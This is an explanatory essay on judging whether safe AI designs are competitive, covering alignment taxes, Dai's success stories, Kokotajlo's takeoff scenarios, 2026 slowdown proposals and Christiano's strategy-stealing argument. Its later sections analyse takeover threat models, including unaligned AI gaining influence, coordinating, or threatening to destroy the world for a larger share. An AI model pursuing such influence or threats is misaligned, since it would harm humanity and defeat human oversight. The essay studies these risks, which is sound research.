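# Competitive at What, and Against Whom: Judging Whether a Safe AI Design Can Keep Up

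## What does it mean to call a safe AI design competitive?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably try to do what people want of them, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes two goals within alignment, preventing a takeover by AI systems and getting them to behave judiciously in society, and argues that the two can conflict. For example, stopping a chatbot from inventing facts serves the second goal, but someone worried about takeover may object because it also makes the system more competent. Discussion of competitiveness grew mostly out of the worry about takeover.

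Making an AI system safer usually involves a tradeoff. Here, a *safe design* is a way of building or deploying an AI system that accepts some limit or drawback in order to be safer. For example, developers might leave dangerous subjects out of the training data or have a person approve every action the system takes. One drawback can be reduced capability. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, training on human feedback has reduced language models' skill at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Another drawback is the money spent on human raters, researchers and computing power.

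Time is also part of it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the first training stage of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees off the teams that push the frontier. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

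The extra cost or lost capability of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative is usually called the *alignment tax* or safety tax. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that the higher this tax is, the stronger the incentive for developers to avoid it and proceed unsafely. Its example is the proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. That would be quite safe, but it would fail because newer systems are so useful that many developers would keep building them. A design therefore has to be competitive as well as safe, and people use "competitive" to mean several different things.

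### Hubinger's four criteria

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, split the test of competitiveness in two. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the proposals on four criteria, of which the first two concern safety and the other two competitiveness.

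*Outer alignment* is the question of whether the developers would like a model that pursued the objective they are training for. *Inner alignment* is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than a different objective that led to equally good scores during training. Hubinger illustrates inner alignment with a maze in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*. Suppose developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, the model may steer expertly to the arrow and ignore the exit.

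The other two criteria are the kinds of competitiveness:

- *Training competitiveness*: whether a team, or a group of teams, with "a reasonable lead" could afford the training method without completely throwing that lead away.
- *Performance competitiveness*: whether the finished system would satisfy the uses people want advanced AI for, such as filling the economic niches they want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to fill.

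Hubinger includes competitiveness criteria because doing nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, but it also doesn't change what would otherwise happen. A good proposal has to lower the overall risk, and he lists some ways it could: by showing others how to build safe advanced AI, by being powerful enough to help with later alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to prevent any rival from catching up.

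The training test specifies a rival (the teams behind the leader) but no tasks, while the performance test specifies tasks (the economic niches) but no rival.

If a training method adds six weeks, a team three months ahead of everyone else keeps its lead, while a team one month ahead falls behind. Hubinger does not say which of these leads is the reasonable one. Read literally, his test is also lenient, since a team that uses up eleven weeks of a twelve-week lead has not completely thrown it away. The performance test, by contrast, does not compare a system with its rivals. A safe system that fills every niche people care about meets the definition even if another company's system fills the same niches at half the price, and few people would call the first system competitive in that market.

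The missing parts reappear when the term is applied. One of the eleven proposals is imitative amplification, repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who can consult the model. Hubinger expects it to be training-competitive for highly cognitive work but not for fine motor control, so it passes if the main economic uses of AGI are cognitive. This judgment about training therefore depends on the choice of tasks. In the interview, the performance test also changes, from economic niches to what the system can do that is "really helpful for reducing existential risk".

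A later paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), renames the first kind "implementation competitiveness" and makes the rival explicit. A proposal now fails on performance if other AI systems that might exist in the world would easily outcompete it. The paper first requires a safe approach to accomplish everything that other ways of training and deploying powerful AI could. Its own approach cannot do that, because it restricts a language model to predicting what humans would do. Within a couple of pages, the paper lowers the requirement to the best that any group of highly capable people could manage in, say, five years, provided this is enough to get through the transition to much stronger systems.

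Training cost and performance seem worth judging separately, even though more training generally improves performance. A single measure, the performance achieved for a given budget, seems adequate for many designs but not for the ones that matter most. Some training methods level off, and past that point extra computing doesn't help. A system that predicts only humans, for example, has a ceiling set by the design itself. Training is also a one-time expense, whereas weak performance hurts every time someone uses the system.

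### Three kinds instead of two

Two months before Hubinger's paper, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had proposed a different division. Daniel Kokotajlo's definitions apply to any AI system, safe or not:

- A system is *performance-competitive* to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems or better.
- It is *cost-competitive* to the extent that it costs less to build or operate than its competitors.
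- It is *date-competitive* to the extent that its makers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

Distinguishing these kinds of competitiveness matters because different kinds win different contests, as Kokotajlo illustrates with three future scenarios. If the first system to pass some threshold wins everything, a design that arrives 100 days late loses even if it is twice as capable and half the price.

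Other alignment researchers replied that three kinds were too many, and between them they proposed merging each possible pair. Hubinger combines cost and date as training competitiveness. Another proposal combined performance and date, because how well most safe designs perform will depend on how much research time goes into them first. The third combined performance and cost into a single overhead, so that a design would be "competitive with X% overhead".

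Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* illustrates the case for that third merger by carrying out the conversion. Suppose alignment training makes a model worse at some task. If the developers can recover the old quality by running the model twice and keeping the better answer, they have used twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. If they need four attempts, but only on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%.

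Kokotajlo replied to the merger that the exchange rate between intelligence and price varies. In a slow economic contest, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. Where powerful factions are trying to outmanoeuvre one another, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. This is a good reply, because a 40% overhead measures only extra computing power, and whether it makes a design lose depends on the kind of contest.

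Leike's three taxes (performance, development and time to deployment) match Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness almost exactly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of training data that contains examples of well-behaved AI, uses two measures, implementation complexity and loss of general capability, which are close to Hubinger's pair. These sources therefore agree fairly well on what kinds of disadvantages to look for.

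Despite this agreement, Kokotajlo compares the safe system with competing systems, while Leike's performance tax compares it with an unaligned baseline, typically the same developer's model before alignment training. A company could have almost no performance tax and still be far behind its competitors because its models were weaker to begin with. Conversely, a company well ahead of the field could have a large performance tax and still have the best system on the market.

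### What a verdict needs

So choosing between two kinds of competitiveness and three does not settle much. Each definition still leaves details unspecified, and three of those details must be specified before "competitive" has a definite meaning.

The first blank is the *task set*, the tasks on which the systems are compared. It could be everything the less safe system can do, the work that people pay for, or only the tasks that determine who ends up holding power.

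The next part is the *comparator*, the system that the safe design has to keep up with. It might be the *contemporaneous rival*, the strongest system that another developer has at the same time. It might be the *own counterfactual*, the system the same developer would have had without the safety constraint, which is roughly Leike's baseline. Or it might be an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

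The last is a *combining rule*, which turns many task-by-task comparisons into one answer. People omit it most often, though changing it alone can reverse the result. Each task's ratio is the safe design's score divided by the comparator's, so 1 means parity and 0 means the safe design cannot do the task at all. Suppose the safe design reaches parity on nine tasks and gets a 0 on a tenth.

| Combining rule | Calculation | Result |
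|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 9 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 |
| Average, half the weight on the tenth task | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | lowest of the ten ratios | 0 |

The systems are the same in every row. An average suits cases where strength on some tasks makes up for weakness on others, as in an economy where people can keep doing the tenth task themselves. The worst case suits a contest where an opponent chooses the task, because the opponent will choose the tenth. Either way, someone also has to decide what score is high enough.

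*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly defines the burden of aligning a model only relative to a stated resource, method, starting state and safety target, where the target consists of a test and a tolerance for failing it. Including the safety target is useful because two designs can each give up 5% of their capability while one ends up much safer, so the equal losses are little help in choosing between them. A judgment of competitiveness therefore always applies to a design at a particular level of safety, and the easiest way to make a design look more competitive is to lower that level.

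### One design, three answers

Hubinger's discussion of *STEM AI* shows what happens when people call a design competitive without specifying at what or against whom. The proposal is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The appeal is that a model with no detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people.

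He is doubtful about performance at first, because confining the system to technical subjects could severely limit its uses. He then judges performance by three standards.

STEM AI may do very well when judged by economic gains. Hubinger thinks that solving technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring benefits, including cures for major illnesses, that easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI. He says that if those benefits are the reason for building advanced AI, STEM AI may be "a perfectly acceptable substitute".

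STEM AI may also do well when judged by power, but by a different route. Its gains could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, which they could use to invest heavily in aligning other, more broadly useful kinds of AI. By this measure, it hardly matters how many economic niches STEM AI does not fill.

STEM AI fails if judged by its help with alignment research. Its safety comes from keeping humans out of the model's reasoning, and aligning AI systems with humans is a problem about humans. Hubinger says it is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot help with this research. He suggests that the system could possibly be aimed at technologies that might assist alignment indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain on a computer, but he thinks it is quite unclear whether that would work.

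The comparison group also changes with the task. For economic gains, Hubinger compares STEM AI with every other form of advanced AI. For alignment research, he compares it with the other ten proposals, all of which are attempts at safety. A decisive strategic advantage is by definition an advantage over everybody. How to combine the three comparisons is also unsettled. An average that gives economic gains a large weight could put STEM AI well ahead, while under a worst-case rule it would fail on strategic advantage alone.

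These answers don't contradict each other, because Hubinger makes each one conditional on what one wants the first advanced AI for. But they do affect each other. He warns that the technology a STEM AI produced could make other kinds of advanced AI much easier to build without making them any more likely to be aligned. So the better the design did on the first yardstick, the more its failure on the third would matter.

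## What is the comparison for?

Hubinger reached three verdicts on STEM AI because he considered three purposes. People usually leave out the purpose. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that researchers often describe their long-term goal as building safe and efficient AI but mean different things by it. He suggested asking them for their "success stories", the scenarios in which their line of research helps bring about a good future. A success story largely settles which tasks and which rival matter, because it describes what the safe design has to achieve and who could get in its way.

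### Five success stories

Dai described five that he had heard over the years:

- *Sovereign singleton*: an autonomous AI of superhuman intelligence takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values.
- *Pivotal tool*: people use an AI that answers questions or carries out assigned tasks to perform one limited but decisive act, such as shutting down all rival AI projects. The AI then stops and waits for instructions.
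- *Corrigible contender*: a partly autonomous AI has no long-term aims of its own and acts on the short-term wishes of its users. ("Corrigible" means that it lets people correct it.) It competes for resources, and ultimately for influence over the future, with similar AIs that serve other users and with any unaligned ones.
- *Interim quality-of-life improver*: the world's powers agree to limit AI while researchers work out how to build a system that is both very safe and very capable. In the meantime people use limited, fairly safe AIs to cure diseases and solve technical problems.
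- *Research assistant*: a project that is ahead builds AIs to help with its research, or to earn money for it, and so turns its lead into a larger one. It then moves on to one of the other stories.

He rated the stories on several dimensions, three of which concern competition:

| Success story | Capability advantage needed over competing agents | Tolerates losing capability for safety | Assumes strong global coordination |
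|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal tool | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible contender | None | No | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Some | No |

The sovereign singleton and the pivotal tool both need a high advantage, yet they can still give up some capability for safety. Dai's reason is that both stories depend on gaining a large lead early and then preventing any later competitor from arising. The lead has to make up for the capability lost to safety only once. Suppose a project could build a system 50% more capable than anyone else's, but making it safe reduces its capability by 30%. The system then has 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times its nearest rival's capability, which is barely ahead. If the reduction is 40%, it has 0.9 times its rival's capability and falls behind. So the "Yes" in those two rows holds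 only if the capability given up is small enough to preserve the lead.

The corrigible contender needs no advantage because it doesn't have to defeat anyone. But it can't afford to be worse either, since the competition never ends. Suppose safe and unsafe AIs each control half of the world's resources, and the unsafe ones increase their holdings by 10% a year while the safe ones manage 9%. After 50 years the safe share has fallen to 39%, and after 200 years to 14%. Nobody should expect constant growth rates for two centuries, but a small handicap that never goes away does add up. (Under the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, there would be no handicap.)

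The interim quality-of-life improver can be much weaker than the best possible AI because the agreement keeps stronger systems from competing with it. Its tolerance for lost capability depends on the "Yes" in the last column. The researcher whom Dai credits with the idea thought the need for coordination could vary. The world may not need strong coordination if limited AIs turn out not to sacrifice competitiveness, but it will if powerful unaligned AI turns out to be very easy to build.

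A safe research assistant can enlarge a developer's lead only if the developer already has one, and it can be only so much worse than a rival's unsafe assistant before the developer loses that lead. Suppose a rival's unsafe assistants double its research speed, while the leader's safe ones make its research 1.5 times as fast. The leader finishes a year's worth of work in 8 months. A rival that started three months' work behind has 15 months' worth to do and finishes in 7.5, so it overtakes the leader. A rival that started six months' work behind needs 9 months, so the leader stays in front.

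Dai left two combinations out of his table for lack of space, a sovereign contender and a corrigible singleton. They help show that competitiveness depends on the second word of each name. "Sovereign" and "corrigible" describe who controls the AI, while "singleton" and "contender" describe whether rivals remain, which determines how much capability the design can give up. Two people can therefore agree on how to build a safe system and still disagree about whether it is competitive. Someone who expects one project to win can give up more capability for safety than someone who expects the competition to last.

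### Which disadvantage loses the contest?

Kokotajlo starts from the contest itself. He offers his three scenarios as illustrations and not as forecasts.

In a *rapid local takeoff*, which he calls FOOM, AI reaches a level of performance after which it improves and its costs fall so fast inside a single lab that the lab's owners gain a decisive strategic advantage. Control over the future then depends mostly on date.

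In a *gradual economic takeover*, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The values of the most popular designs shape the future, so the design with the best combination of cost and performance wins, and the date it becomes available hardly matters.

The *final conflict* takes place in the same economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade competing through propaganda, alliances and cold warfare. A poorer faction with better strategy can beat a richer one, so the quality of each faction's AI advisers matters most and their price much less.

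His project that is twice as capable, half the price and 100 days late loses in a rapid takeoff, the only case to which he applies the example. In a gradual takeover lasting thirty years, 100 days is about 1% of the time, and the project leads on capability and price, the two things that matter there. In a final conflict lasting a decade, it misses about 3% of the time and has much better advisers for the rest. So the same project probably wins two of the three contests.

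Kokotajlo also assesses three safety proposals, calling his comments "mere hot takes". *Value learning* means training state-of-the-art AIs to have human values. He expects it to be slow to get right but then to add little expense and reduce performance only slightly, which suits a gradual takeover. *Iterated distillation and amplification*, which is similar to Hubinger's imitative amplification, is quicker to develop but weaker and more expensive. In a rapid takeoff that may not matter, because the system only has to pass the threshold, and the first project able to do so could probably attract enough investment to cover the extra cost. *Impact regularisation* makes an AI avoid having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo suspects that it would do fine in the ordinary economy but very badly in the final conflict, because an AI that avoids having an impact would be of little use in advising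 a world leader.

Impact regularisation also shows why knowing the kind of competition is not enough to judge a design. Performance matters in both the gradual takeover and the final conflict, but the tasks are different, so the same design is competitive in one and not in the other.

Kokotajlo has a more general worry about any plan in which aligned AIs compete with unaligned ones, because some of the unaligned AIs will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners. If the gains from this are small, they matter only in extremely intense competition over cost and performance. They also take time to accumulate, so competition is dangerous when date doesn't matter. But if only date matters, there is no time for alignment, so he hopes for something in between.

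### From purposes to tasks and rivals

Putting the success stories and the scenarios together gives a mapping like this:

| What the safe design is for | Tasks that count | What to compare it with | Affordable shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or overtaking all rivals | Those the decisive act requires, or AI research itself in a rapid takeoff | The strongest system anyone else has at that moment | Up to the size of the lead |
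| Keeping influence in a lasting competition | Everything that wins resources or influence | All strong rivals, including unaligned ones, for as long as the competition lasts | Almost none |
| Winning a share of the economy | Paid work | The systems customers could buy instead | A little, if the price makes up for it |
| Advising a faction in a power struggle | Strategy, forecasting, persuasion | The other factions' advisers | Little in quality, a lot in price |
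| Improving lives while an agreement holds | Medicine, science, everyday needs | Life without the system, and whatever a cheat could build | Large |
| Speeding up research | Research tasks | The same team without it, and the speed of rival teams | Some, depending on the lead |

The mapping is a judgment, and some of the cells are debatable. In particular, the quality-of-life improver still has to be compared with unsafe AI, though it may seem to need no rival. The worse the permitted systems are, the more a country or company gains by secretly building a better one, so the comparison affects whether the agreement will hold.

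The third column omits the same company's unconstrained model. Comparing the safe system with that model measures what the developer gives up by being careful. This helps predict whether the developer will be careful, but it does not show whether the safe system can do its job.

The mapping is also useful for purposes that Dai did not list. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a Race to the Top. The company tries to show that responsible practices are possible, then relies on competition for staff and customers to make other companies copy them. He says this works better for the company in the lead, though it works to some extent from behind, and he acknowledges a tension because being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues more sharply that if Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence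 to lead on safety, it induces others to run both races too.

If the purpose is to set an example, the design has to be good enough that talented people want to work on it and customers want to buy it. This is a much lower bar than matching the strongest rival on every task, so the Race to the Top does not by itself justify staying at the very front.

### When coordination removes the need to compete

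If every developer accepts the same limit, a safety measure that reduces capability by 30% puts nobody at a disadvantage. The measure doesn't have to be competitive if an agreement or a law requires everyone to use it, and in 2026 many people inside the industry began asking for such an agreement or law.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

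Amodei called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The other steps depend on other companies and governments, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the US lead.

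Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But they may not have been endorsing the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would ease competition for customers but do almost nothing about a race for decisive strategic advantage, because each lab would still have its strongest system in-house.

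Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China called the idea a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, add that the profit motive was another obstacle, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the risks, but it does suggest that a limit on everyone's speed isn't neutral, because it tends to preserve whatever ranking exists when it begins.

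The proposals became more specific at the end of November, when Amodei's second essay outlined a law for frontier companies only. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. It would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. He says self-regulation is not enough because one company that does not comply could endanger the public.

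Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a delay four to six times as long when everyone has to accept it, which gives a rough idea of how much competition shortens the delay a company will accept alone. The comparison is rough because he describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments and says the delay could grow.

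OpenAI made the same argument about competition on the same day. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and shared safety standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. The company says its own pause in September had "a real competitive cost". It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it names neither a threshold nor anyone to enforce it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, whereas Amodei still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

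By early December 2026 the industry widely agreed that somebody should coordinate, but the binding limits that Amodei, Casar and Sanders wanted were still only proposals. Compliance is also hard to check. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment, but thezvi thinks they have not been given fully employee-like access, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide. If that is right, competition is hindering the verification that would make it safe for labs to compete less.

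Partial coordination may be worth more than it seems, because if American labs hold back their releases, Chinese labs have less to learn from and slow down as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely, for example by learning from the outputs of released models or copying proven methods. Restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead substantially but probably not eliminate it.

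These are estimates about something nobody has tried. Still, the argument undermines the unstated assumption in most comparisons that the rival's speed stays the same whatever the safe developer does. When the rival is following, the safe developer's caution slows the rival somewhat too.

### What if nobody knows which scenario holds?

This is the real situation, and it is the most serious problem for the mapping. Amodei believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. If so, that would point towards a contest over dates. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress. Neither statement establishes that one lab would pull away from the rest, which Kokotajlo's rapid takeoff requires.

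Requiring a design to pass in every scenario doesn't help in choosing among Kokotajlo's three proposals, because it rules out all three. Value learning is too slow for the rapid takeoff, amplification is at a disadvantage in the gradual one, and impact regularisation fails in the final conflict.

Weighting the scenarios by probability works better, provided that one also considers which failures are reversible. Take two designs. *Late* is Kokotajlo's excellent project that arrives 100 days behind, and it succeeds unless there is a rapid takeoff. *Prompt* arrives on time but is weaker and more expensive. It succeeds in a rapid takeoff, and in the slower scenarios it succeeds only if its makers manage to fix its weaknesses in time. Call the probability of a rapid takeoff *p* and the chance of a successful fix *r*. Then Late succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and Prompt with probability *p*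 + (1 − *p*)*r*. Prompt is the better choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > 1 − *r*.

If nobody can fix Prompt later (*r* = 0), it is better only when a rapid takeoff is more likely than not. If the chance of a fix is 50%, the probability of a rapid takeoff need only be above one in three, and if the chance is 80%, above one in six. The example is simplified, and nobody has measured *r*, but it shows that a fast scenario can deserve more weight than its probability suggests, because a slow world allows time for repairs. The reasoning weakens if customers or governments commit early to a stronger unsafe system and won't switch back.

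The size of the lead also matters. A 100-day delay would use up about half of the six to seven months by which ChinaTalk thinks American labs lead Chinese ones, but it would lose a takeoff race against an American rival a few weeks behind. A developer can know roughly which of these rivals it faces even when it doesn't know which scenario it is in.

Developers also partly create this scenario themselves. If every lab believes that the first to arrive will win, each of them hurries, and the date matters more than it otherwise would. This is one of the better arguments for building the tools to slow down before anyone is sure they are necessary, since an agreement could slow development, make dates matter less, and leave more of the safe designs viable.

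The uncertainty matters less for early research than for deployment. In reply to Dai, another researcher argued that the field was so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the success stories. That seems fair for work such as understanding what goes on inside a model. But a company deciding whether to spend 100 days making its next system safer has to bet on a particular scenario, even if it doesn't say so.

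## Must a safe design match unsafe ones on every task?

The strictest standard requires a safe design to match less safe systems at everything they can do. It makes most sense for people who expect safe and unsafe AIs to compete for a very long time, as Dai's corrigible contender has to.

The best case for this answer starts from an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2019, though his own conclusion was more moderate. He based the argument on a theorem by the researcher Jessica Taylor about how much a large group can be sure of winning from a small one.

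### How a majority can copy a minority

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor studies games in which players divide a fixed total. Each player chooses an action, then receives a share that depends on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact about the world. Shares can be zero but not negative. A game is *symmetric* if it makes no difference who the players are, so two players who swap actions also swap shares.

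Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* greater than 1. Taylor proves that if the coalition knows the other side's strategy, it can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With *k* = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players gets at least 99%. The proof works like this:

1. The majority divides itself into 99 groups, each as big as the opposing 1%.
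2. Each group plays the opposing side's strategy, independently of the other groups.
3. There are now 100 groups of equal size with the same strategy, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share.
4. The 100 shares can't add up to more than the total, so the opposing side expects at most 1% and the majority gets the rest.

The majority doesn't have to understand the world for this to work, because if the opposing side happens to have bet on the right technology, so have the 99 groups that copied it. The majority doesn't need better coordination either, because each group has to coordinate only as many players as the opposing side does.

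A majority can get less than its proportional share if its size isn't a multiple of the minority's. Suppose five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour split the money. Two allies who pick different colours always beat the other three players. If the three all pick blue, one ally collects four dollars and the other pays one. If two pick blue and one picks red, one ally collects $1.50 and the other pays a dollar. The three do best when two of them copy the allies, but the third then has to pay. After converting the payments into shares of a fixed total, the three players, who are 60% of the group, get 50%. That is exactly what the theorem guarantees them, because 60% is between 1/2 and 2/3. This problem doesn't arise at 99 to 1, because 99 is a multiple of 1.

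### Which tasks does the argument cover?

Christiano extends Taylor's reasoning about games to the future of the world. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans, helped by aligned AI, control the other 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

The condition in that sentence is called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible when its owners can decide later what to do with it, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the idea in his 2025 talk *Can goodness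 compete?* with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. A competitor with human values does everything the paperclip maker does until it is time to use the resources.

"Stealing" is a misleading word for this, because neither side has to watch and copy the other. The term comes from an argument in game theory that in certain symmetric board games the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. Similarly, Christiano imagines an aligned AI finding good strategies by the same procedure as the unaligned one. This answers the worry that copying always comes too late, as it would in a duel, but it requires the aligned AI to be just as good at finding strategies.

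So "every task" means every task through which someone could gain lasting influence. A safe AI can be worse at writing limericks. But many tasks still qualify, including earning money, doing research, negotiating, winning allies, defending computer networks and fighting wars. Almost any paid skill counts because money buys influence, and nobody knows in advance which skills will matter most. The groups can't copy a strategy that depends on something their AI can't do.

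The damage from a missing skill depends on how much influence the skill gives access to. Suppose persuasion accounts for 5% of all the influence anyone will ever gain, and the safe AIs can't do it at all. The unaligned 1% takes that 5% unopposed, gets 1% of the rest, and ends up with about 6%. If the missing skill is winning wars, the unaligned 1% may end up with everything. This is the worst-case rule for combining tasks, except that the influence available from each task limits the damage.

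Some researchers doubt the 99-to-1 starting point. One asked how the world would ever get there, since unaligned systems will probably end up with most of the resources if nobody can align AI. The scenario fits a world that has mostly solved alignment but where a few unaligned systems appear, by accident or because someone wants them. Outside that world, the theorem is of very little use. Taylor also shows that no strategy can guarantee a minority a significant share in every such game.

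### Advantages that humans can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. If every smart AI wants to make paperclips, building a smart AI is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Most of the other failures could happen even if the aligned AI is as capable as the unaligned one.

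Persuasion causes two problems. First, an attacker can influence an AI that does whatever a particular person wants by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in very controlled settings, but Christiano expects that many would not accept this. Second, it may be easier to persuade people to adopt some values than others. He imagines a world in which it is easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to convince them of something subtler. People with simple values could then persuade others in a way that people with subtle values couldn't match, possibly well before AI becomes very powerful.

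Reckless people, who don't care whether the world survives, have an advantage because they can use productive but dangerous strategies that careful people have to avoid. Christiano doesn't consider this a big deal, since he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He is less sure about a related failure, in which the unaligned 1% threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The other 99% can't copy the threat, because they want to keep the world intact. This seems more worrying than ordinary recklessness, as one successful threat would raise the unaligned share from 1% to 50%.

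AIs with explicit goals may coordinate more easily than humans. They can agree on a precise compromise between their goals and pursue it together, while humans who want flexible influence need institutions to govern whatever they gain together. Unaligned AIs could therefore work very efficiently while the humans fail to form 99 equally efficient groups. Christiano thinks people have reasonable ways of coordinating, so he doesn't expect this to be a large problem.

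Lastly, people care about things other than the far future. If an AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on long-term influence and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, Christiano says it wouldn't be surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. (The exact figure is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%.) He considers this a one-time advantage that a majority might partly reverse by, for example, taxing savers. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value, if on reflection people would wish they had cared more about the long term.

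Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a starting point. Some readers concluded from the same list that the assumption is mostly false. Much of this disagreement depends on whether each failure of the assumption causes a fixed loss or a growing one.

### One-off losses and slower growth

This arithmetic is a simple illustration, not Christiano's own. Suppose the aligned side starts with 99 units of resources and the unaligned side with 1. A one-time loss of half its effectiveness leaves the aligned side with the equivalent of 49.5 units against 1. Its share of the future falls from 99% to about 98% (49.5 / 50.5).

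If the aligned side instead grows 10 percentage points a year more slowly, its advantage after *t* years is 99 × e^(−0.1*t*) to 1. The two sides are equal after about 46 years (*t* = ln 99 / 0.1). The table gives the aligned side's share under several handicaps.

| Handicap of the aligned side | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as effective, once | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
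| Grows 1 point a year more slowly | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| Grows 5 points a year more slowly | 98.4% | 89.0% | 40.0% |
| Grows 10 points a year more slowly | 97.3% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

After ten years the one-off loss and the 10-point handicap look much alike, so a short trial could easily mistake one for the other.

The calculation assumes that growth rates stay constant and compound continuously, that both sides reinvest everything, that there is always more to acquire, and that neither side attacks, taxes or converts the other. Changing these assumptions can help or hurt the aligned side. For example, if the two sides have claimed everything worth owning after 20 years, the 10-point handicap leaves the aligned side with 93%. But if the aligned side starts with 60% instead of 99%, the same handicap reduces its share to half in about four years, and a one-off halving of its resources reduces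 its share to 43% immediately.

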